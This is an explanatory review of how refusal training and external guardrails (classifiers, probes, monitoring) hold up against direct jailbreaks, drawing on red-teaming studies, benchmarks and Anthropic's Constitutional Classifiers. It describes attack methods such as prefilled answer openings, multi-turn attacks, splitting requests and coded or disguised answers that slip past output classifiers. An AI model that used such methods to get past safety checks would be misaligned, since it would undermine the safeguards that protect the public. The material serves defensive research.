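# When a chat model's own alignment is enough against direct jailbreaks, and when external guardrails are needed

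## Refusal training, external guardrails and direct jailbreaks

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out instructions, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Chat models learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a user write malware, commit fraud or build a weapon. Developers have two broad ways to withhold that help. They can train the model to refuse, which builds the refusal into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In discussions of jailbreaks, this trained tendency is called the model's built-in alignment, although "alignment" has a wider meaning elsewhere in AI research. Developers can also add external guardrails, which are separate systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

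A direct jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. External guardrails add delay, use computing power and block some users who meant no harm, so they are unnecessary where refusal training is enough to stop these prompts by itself.

### How a model learns to refuse

Before any refusal training, a language model only continues text. The developer first shows it example conversations and adjusts the weights so that the example answers become more probable, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Most examples are ordinary questions with good answers. A few pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Training minimises this quantity over the whole mixture D:

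$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, y_t is its next token (a word or piece of a word), and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token. The formula treats refusals like any other answer, so the model learns to imitate them the same way it learns to imitate a good summary or a recipe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments by Bianchi and colleagues from 2023, estimates that refusals usually need to make up only about 5% of the training examples, which is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That result covers toxic prompts in general and is weak evidence of how the model will handle prompts written to get around a refusal.

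Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the older form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers. Newer methods score answers against a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and consults the policy before answering. OpenAI then trains the new model on that reasoning and answer but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the new model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement stage, the reward for each answer is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0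 and 1 (r = h × s).

Some invented scores show which answers this favours. Complete instructions for building a bomb might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that explains why and suggests something safe and useful might get a reward of 0.7. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards this last kind of answer.

Neither stage teaches the model a fixed rule. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to refuse by the older all-or-nothing approach. They wrote two prompts asking for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that began "Tell me how to". A rule about the information itself would have given the same result both times. o3 had instead learned to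 respond to how malicious a request sounds, which the user controls.

A chat model writes by choosing each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) argue that a harmful prompt raises the probability of refusal words even in weakly aligned models, but that the model still complies when other words remain more likely. They compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published: the standard one, one with extra safety training, and an "uncensored" one tuned for maximal helpfulness. On two standard sets of harmful prompts, more than 45% of the uncensored model's responses still counted as refusals or as only slightly helpful. The researchers interpret this as safety awareness left over from the original training on text. That may be right, but the measure combines refusals with weak answers, and small models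 often give weak answers for other reasons.

The training method also affects how a model computes refusals internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small open models to refuse using supervised examples, examples with written-out reasoning, and preferences. The reasoning-based method produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models, while the model's architecture affected how reliably the researchers could steer refusal by intervening on its internals. Two models can therefore refuse the same test prompts through different internal computations. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating any of the current methods as a reliable defence where security is critical.

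### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a hosted model (one that people can reach only through its developer's service) for working ransomware.

An input classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the chat model, that labels each request as allowed or forbidden before the chat model answers. If the label is "forbidden", the chat model never answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a version in which the user of Claude Fable 5 gets a notice and the forbidden request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The developer owns the classifier and can replace it without retraining the chat model. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often. A company that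 builds a product on a hosted model can add its own classifier in front of the developer's, but it cannot switch off the developer's without permission.

If the classifier misses the request, the model's built-in alignment is the next defence. Removing it means altering the weights, and only the developer holds the weights of a hosted model. Fine-tuning services are a partial exception, because they let customers train a copy of the model further, which can weaken its refusals. The developer can also make one model stricter for some users than for others. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, which it tightens for accounts it has flagged as potentially high risk. While the model works on the request, the developer may also run an activation probe, a small classifier that classifies the model's internal states instead of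 its text. Probes still count as external guardrails, because the model's own behaviour does not depend on them.

If the model starts to write the ransomware, an output classifier checks the text and can stop it before the user has anything usable. Whoever controls the service controls both this classifier and the input classifier.

The last safeguard is account monitoring, which searches past conversations for patterns of misuse so that the developer can restrict or ban the account. It cannot undo an answer already given, but it can cut short an attack that needs many conversations and flag accounts for stricter treatment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the same sequence for cyber misuse: refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and then offline detection.

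Layered safeguards combine a chat model's built-in alignment with one or more external guardrails, so that one can catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, found an example in late 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of one OpenAI model. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the production safeguards on, the system refused every request, so a customer would not have noticed that the model's trained refusals were mostly missing. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused 100% without the classifiers. The model's own refusals matter to SecureBio because a jailbreak can get past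 a classifier, and a developer may turn classifiers off for trusted customers.

All of this assumes that a provider hosts the model. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, and whoever does so decides whether to use classifiers and keeps the only logs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 frontier systems, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

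### Plain requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions

The ransomware request above was a plain harmful request, in which the user simply asked for what they wanted. A direct jailbreak has the same aim but adds something to stop the model from refusing. Jailbreaks can come from ordinary users who share them, search algorithms that refine a prompt automatically, or other language models that testers use to write them.

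Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else, is a separate problem from how well refusal holds against the user. The user is the victim of such an attack, so banning the user's account would make no sense. A good score against hidden instructions also doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstands 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in its internal test, and it measures resistance to jailbreaks in separate tests. The terms are easy to confuse because OpenAI also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the developer or operator, whether or not the user wants anything harmful.

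### What the test figures measure

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, with its developer's or operator's knowledge. Red-teamers report their results in several ways, and the figures are easy to mix up.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a usable answer under a given attack. The break rate per attempt is the chance that a single attempt gets past all of the tested system's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Each tester sets the threshold for "most". Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request.

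The table below gives invented results for one hosted model with its classifiers on. The tester has 100 harmful requests and tries one attack 20 times on each.

| What the tester counts | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the system answers when asked plainly | 1 of 100 | Baseline without an attack: 1% |
| Harmful requests the attack gets answered at least once in 20 tries | 64 of 100 | Attack success rate: 64% |
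| Single tries that get past every safeguard | 100 of 2,000 | Break rate per attempt: 5% |
| Whether the attack reaches the tester's threshold of 80 requests | No | Universal jailbreak: none found |
| Harmless requests the system refuses or blocks | 30 of 1,000 | Over-refusal: 3% |

This system stopped 95% of attempts, but one attack got past it on nearly two thirds of the requests. That attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak if the tester had set the threshold at half the requests.

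The type of attack matters just as much. In tests by the networking company Cisco, single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time, while attacks over several turns succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Lite, however, the multi-turn rate was almost 35 percentage points lower than the single-message rate. Results also depend on which layers of protection were on. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model without the production classifiers, so those tests measure only built-in alignment, and attacks should succeed less often against the product.

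Over-refusal should be reported with the other figures because a developer can always lower the break rate by refusing more requests, and a system that refuses everything has a break rate of zero. Anthropic openly made a milder version of this tradeoff with Fable 5, whose classifiers block some probably harmless cybersecurity requests as a "safety margin", so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary tends to reach harmless material.

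### Three meanings of "enough"

The easiest standard to meet is that no casual user gets the model to comply with a harmful request. A casual user asks outright, rewords the request a few times, or pastes in a trick from the internet, and gives up if that fails. Plain harmful requests and publicly known jailbreaks are a fair test of this standard.

A stricter standard is that no expert succeeds within a set budget of working time, money or attempts. AISI counts the hours its specialists need. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a dollar cost for breaking each model. OpenAI's multi-turn test sets a budget of n attacks, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

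The strictest standard is that nobody succeeds, whatever they spend.

AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse, and the results show how much the choice of standard matters. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, so it fails even the casual-user standard, at least against anyone who knew of that weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, so it would stop casual users and an expert who spent an afternoon on it, but not one who spent two days. AISI found a universal jailbreak for both, so neither meets the strictest standard.

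The right size for the budget depends on what a successful attacker gains. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools rates zero, and the other factors are not considered. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, but the same output today would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. By this reasoning, a model that is poor at refusing can still be safe enough if its answers add nothing to what a search engine or a weaker model would supply. AISI similarly cautions, about its own figures, that a model that complies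 may still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use.

As for the strictest standard, AISI's report, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. Its stated aim is to find and fix the major jailbreaks before malicious users find them. This is a version of the budget standard, with the budget set by how much effort those users are willing to make.

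## Aligned models tested with no guardrail

To measure how well built-in alignment works alone, researchers need to test a model without external guardrails. They usually can't do this with hosted models because outsiders can't tell which classifiers are running. Most of the research therefore uses open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines. These are usually smaller and less capable than the leading hosted models, which refuse nearly every harmful request that a user states plainly.

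### What refusal training is worth

The simplest test compares an aligned model with a similar one that lacks the alignment. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an unaligned Dolphin model, from a series whose makers remove refusals from the fine-tuning data. Both models received the same mix of plainly unsafe requests and jailbreaks that earlier researchers had collected from the internet, with no attack tailored to either model.

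With no defence added, the attacks succeeded 33% to 39% of the time on the aligned model and 52% to 60% on the unaligned model, depending on the experiment. Alignment therefore prevented between a quarter and two fifths of the successes, a modest reduction. The comparison is also slightly imperfect because the unaligned model, Dolphin, was built on Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1.

Wong and colleagues then added three defences, one at a time:

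| Defence | Attack success rate, aligned model | Attack success rate, unaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and reword the prompt, then add a stricter system instruction if it looks risky | 36% → 28% | 60% → 55% |
| Steer the model's internal states towards refusal while it writes | 38.5% → 31.5% | 52% → 29.5% |
| Have one extra model rewrite the prompt and another judge the answer | about 33% → 0% | 0% after the defence |

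The paper concludes that the aligned model was safer under every defence, but in its own figures the unaligned model did slightly better with steering. An external guardrail got the perfect score in the last row, and a weak kind of evidence supports that score. The results include the added computation but no over-refusal rate, and a score of zero means little without one.

Two small models are a narrow basis for any general figure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tested 39 text systems in a similar way. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, started from 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. They put each prompt to each system plainly, then applied every attack in their collection to every prompt and tried again. Their headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

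$$\text{Resilience Gap} = S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Across the 39 systems, the share of answers that a judge model labeled safe fell from 79.9% without an attack to 60.1% under jailbreak attack. Every system scored lower under attack, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on a five-grade scale. For weapons of mass destruction, the safe share fell from 79.9% to 56.4%. It fell least for sexual content, where it was already only 59.3% without an attack.

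The judge made enough errors to put the size of the gap in doubt. On a sample with known labels, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If those error rates held throughout the jailbreak tests, where it flagged 40% of answers, only about 19% were actually unsafe. The rates cannot have held in the plain tests, where the judge flagged 20% of answers, because that many false alarms would have led it to flag about 30% even if every answer were safe. Some of the gap may therefore come from extra false alarms on answers to jailbreaks.

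In another respect, the gap understates the danger because it weights every attack equally, while a user who tries several will keep the one that works. Every attack except the weakest lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points.

It is also unclear whether any of the 39 systems had filters. All were open-weight models, but Goel and colleagues chose them partly based on whether a commercial hosting vendor already offered them, and a vendor can add its own filters. Outsiders cannot check because MLCommons published the results without naming the systems. The scores probably reflect mostly built-in alignment, but filters may have affected some of them.

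### Which models hold better

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 32 open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own machines, so there is less doubt about whether filters affected the results. The models came from 13 families and had between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. The roughly 22,000 prompts came from five public test sets, two of which include 56 known jailbreak techniques. A judge model voted nine times on each response, and the majority decided the verdict.

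Safety varied greatly by developer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families, while Mistral's 2023 models, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were the weakest. The safest single model, GPT-OSS-20B, beat others by up to 55% on average. Newer models were not always safer. Three from the second half of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year old. Safety could still improve within one company, as it did at Mistral, whose 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% below that of its 2023 predecessor.

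Larger models were not consistently safer. They were in the Gemma family, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-distilled families the larger models were easier to break. Li and colleagues give more importance to training data and methods than to size. Their starkest example is distillation, in which developers train one model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. After Llama-3.1-70B was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, attacks that added encouraging text to the prompt succeeded 58.6% of the time on one test set, up from 7.9%. The extra training was meant to improve reasoning, but the model lost much of its refusal behaviour in the process.

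It is less clear whether reasoning itself makes models safer. Li and colleagues present it as a significant advantage, and the three safest models all reason before they answer. But ten of the models can run with reasoning on or off, and the detailed figures for four of these suggest the opposite. On a test set full of jailbreaks, the four had an average attack success rate of 9.3% with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on. Much of that increase comes from the scoring, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. The rate with reasoning on was 10.8% when only final answers were counted. The judge also sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. For one of the four, Qwen3-32B, reasoning nearly doubled the rate even in final answers, from 7.0% to 13.3%.

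Reasoning helped most against an attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer. The strongest version of this attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time on one test set without reasoning, and never with it. Across all the models, control of the opening raised attack success by 35 to 41 percentage points, while similar text in the user's prompt raised it by only 3 to 5. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the opening, and some hosted services let programmers do so, but a person typing into a chat window can't. Li and colleagues rank the models by their worst result over several attacks of both kinds, so the ranking is a better guide to downloaded models than to chat products.

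A model with a good average can also fail completely against a single prompt. Gemma-3-27B was among the five safest models, but one publicly available role-play prompt worked on it every time, which is enough to fail the casual-user standard.

### Strengthening refusal from within

If training methods matter more than size, better training should improve refusal. One line of work, which began in 2024 with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, trains models to reason explicitly about written safety policies before they answer. The supervised stage of GPT-5's training follows the same pattern.

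Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to draft an answer before checking whether it is safe. A jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the answer tends to reveal it. Each training example contains a short summary of the answer the user wants, an analysis of that summary against the safety policy, and then either a full answer or a refusal. An uncensored model supplied the harmful drafts. The user sees only the final answer or refusal.

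They built about 80,000 such examples, half of them or more from harmless requests, some of which imitate the form of a jailbreak. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded safe drafts, safe final answers and a willingness to answer harmless requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Stage of training | Safe answers, averaged over plain requests and seven attacks | Safe answers when another model keeps rewriting the attack | Harmless requests answered | Average on maths, coding and knowledge tests |
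|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.1% | 26.2% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| After supervised training | 90.5% | 69.7% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 57.6% |

Unusually, over-refusal fell while safety rose, but scores on general tests dropped by two to four points and answers grew longer. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, took about a third longer on maths problems, although Cao and colleagues also trained a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions.

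Two other judges gave nearly the same averages, 98.3% and 99.6%, so the high figures in the table don't seem to come from using the same model to judge safety and to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. Safe answers also rose from 42.5% to 99.7% on an attack absent from training, so the improvement wasn't limited to the three attacks that had supplied training examples.

The trained model with no guardrail did better than the original model with an output classifier, which raised the original's average to 78.1%. On two of the attacks, the small trained model gave safe answers 93.3% of the time after supervised training alone, compared with 43.0% for GPT-4.1 and 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, both much more capable models. Cao and colleagues' own imitation of deliberative alignment reached 90.0%, which is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's version. All of these attacks were automated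 and public, and specialists who spent hours on this one model might well have found a new one that worked.

Alignment can also fail after an answer has begun. Refusals in training data nearly always come in the first few words, so a model learns to refuse there and tends to carry on once past that point. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of harmful text at the start of an answer could cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

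Developers can train models to break off a harmful answer partway through, a method called deep alignment. Before this training, Google's Gemma-2-9B almost never refused once its answer contained 500 tokens of harmful text. Afterward, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The training made almost no difference against jailbreaks in the user's prompt. One automated attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% before. On Llama 2, the same kind of training did reduce jailbreaks, but the model refused more harmless requests.

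Zhang and colleagues made the model reassess its answer while writing it, without changing its weights. At regular intervals, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which training has tied closely to the decision to refuse. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If they contain a refusal, the system stops the main answer. With this check, Gemma refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

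A second version replaces the side branch with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the marker. It caught at least 99.7% of the same harmful continuations. Against four kinds of jailbreak prompt, it cut the average attack success rate on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 6.2% for the side-branch version. Gemma by itself refused 14.0% of these prompts, but the figures for the two checks count only the prompts the checks flagged.

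The classifier version is an activation probe, so it is an external guardrail. The side-branch version is a borderline case because the refusal comes from the model's own weights, but an operator has to run the check.

### What a long enough prompt can do

Better training can make refusal much harder to break. Whether it could ever make it unbreakable is partly a mathematical question. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that will bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. (*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns a different limit, the best that any training algorithm can achieve for a fixed reward and a fixed starting model.)

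The proof treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P is the probability the model gives to each piece of text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because text that P₋ would be likely to produce is evidence that P₋ is the part at work. The proof assumes that each sentence typical of P₋ adds more than some fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. The odds start out tiny, but they grow exponentially with the number of sentences. A prompt of this length is enough:

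$$|s^*| = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The length is measured in sentences, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad part. If β is 2, ε is 0.1 and the bad part has a weight of one in a billion, the formula gives a length of about 12 sentences. If further training makes the bad part another billion times rarer, the length rises only to about 23.

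Common safeguards of the time increase the prompt length needed for a jailbreak but don't make one impossible. The required length grows in proportion to the length of any protective instruction at the start of the conversation. Generating n answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only log n divided by β. In a conversation, the model's refusals push the weights back towards the good part, so the user has to supply more text.

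Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B, a chat model with ordinary safety training. They couldn't extract a badly behaved part from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original model with sentences from the copy. Their fitted values implied that the model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and its behaviour did change at around that length. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are easier to display than working knowledge of a weapon.

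The theorem assumes that some trace of bad behaviour remains in the model, which is easy to satisfy because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. It also assumes that the bad part of the model behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit these assumptions. Training a model to recover in mid-answer is an attempt to make it fit them less well. Zhang and colleagues also found that harm becomes easier to detect in the model's internal states as harmful text accumulates, so the text that pushes the model towards a bad answer can also help a check to stop it.

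Even where the assumptions hold, a prompt's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the badly behaved part, which an attacker on a hosted model normally can't do. That attacker has to search, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the search takes. It is compatible with both of AISI's results on biological misuse, where one system was broken within minutes and the other only after hours. It is also compatible with the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where two hosted systems broke for under $300 each and two others held. The theorem is therefore evidence against a model meeting the strictest standard, that nobody succeeds whatever they spend, but it can't settle whether a model passes a test with a fixed budget.

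The formula also implies that attackers need more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, yet Cisco found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time in one message and 73.35% over several. The underlying model assumes fixed sentences, so it leaves out the advantage of a person or program that reads each refusal and adjusts the next message. The effect varied by model, however. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models Cisco tested, and some of those eight were more vulnerable to single messages.

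The theorem applies to the probabilities of a model with fixed weights. It doesn't cover a classifier that blocks the finished answer, so a prompt that is certain to jailbreak the model may still fail against the whole system.

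## The same model with and without classifiers

The most direct way to measure what a guardrail adds is to attack the same model with and without it. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version in January 2025, and a year later Anthropic published a successor that needs much less compute.

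### How the first version works

The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows topics such as common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed topics essential, because without it the classifiers block too much harmless chemistry content.

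A version of Claude without safety training then generates requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate these examples, reword them, or reformat them as known jailbreaks, and a language model generates more attacks. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate a new training set without waiting for real cases of misuse.

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned on these examples to label the whole prompt. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

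The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, because users of a chat product see the words as they appear. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Training minimises this quantity for each example:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p_k\big)$$

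Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, T is the answer's length in tokens, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by λ, and it stabilises training. During training, p_k gradually changes from the estimate at token k to the highest estimate up to that token. This matches deployment, where one high estimate ends the answer.

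When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. To see how much harm this could do, the researchers cut off blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the text before the cutoff was already harmful.

### What the classifiers added

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave outside red-teamers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. About 183 people actively took part over two months and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, as estimated from usage logs. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

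Nobody got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six questions, but none succeeded on more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the system tested for those 3,000 hours was too restrictive to sell.

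The researchers then ran a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts against several configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with its normal refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked without it, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. But this sample understates the effect of refusal training. The red-teamers were also trying to get past classifiers, so they often reworded questions until they looked innocent, and even a model without safety training seldom gave harmful answers to the reworded questions. The 14% is also a poor guide to how often jailbreaks would succeed against Claude without classifiers, because attackers who didn't face classifiers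 could use cruder and more effective prompts.

A second test gives a better idea of that. Anthropic built improved classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. (Claude alone therefore blocked 14% of these prompts, not to be confused with the 14% that succeeded in the earlier test.) The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% applies to strong attacks, not to jailbreaks in general.

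The improved classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this rise as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on how much the constitution forbids. With the prototype's wider list of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

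In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but then four participants got all eight answers, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could update them or investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

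Partial successes matter less when a project has many steps, which is why researchers test for universal jailbreaks in particular. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with 50 steps that must all work. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with full instructions and 50% with half the detail. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions. An attacker who got full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest would have an average chance of 77% per step. The chance of finishing all 50 would be roughly two in a million, compared with about 8% with full detail on every step. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and repeat a failed step, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

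### The successor

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the first version. Some attackers broke a request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer, and the output classifier missed the harm because it checked the answer without the question.

Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions. It scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance even less.

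A single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, replaced the pair of classifiers. Red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it, but it took 50% more compute to run because a larger model had to check every answer.

To save compute, a lighter classifier first screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious, about 10% of the total, to the more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the user gets a refusal only if the second classifier also flags the exchange.

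The researchers then replaced the first screen with an activation probe. A language model computes thousands of numbers at every layer for each token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model they use as an illustration, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

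Two details of the training made a large difference. The probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. The training also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and with equal weights the probe would learn to give every such opening an intermediate score.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score combines both:

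$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the versions. Each z is a harm score before conversion to a probability. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
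|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added computation is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system would add roughly 1% more computation if applied to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

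The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about one in nine. The guarded model changed here too. The first version guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Opus 4, and the last Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on their first comparison because the classifiers provide most of the robustness, which fits the 2025 results. They also changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

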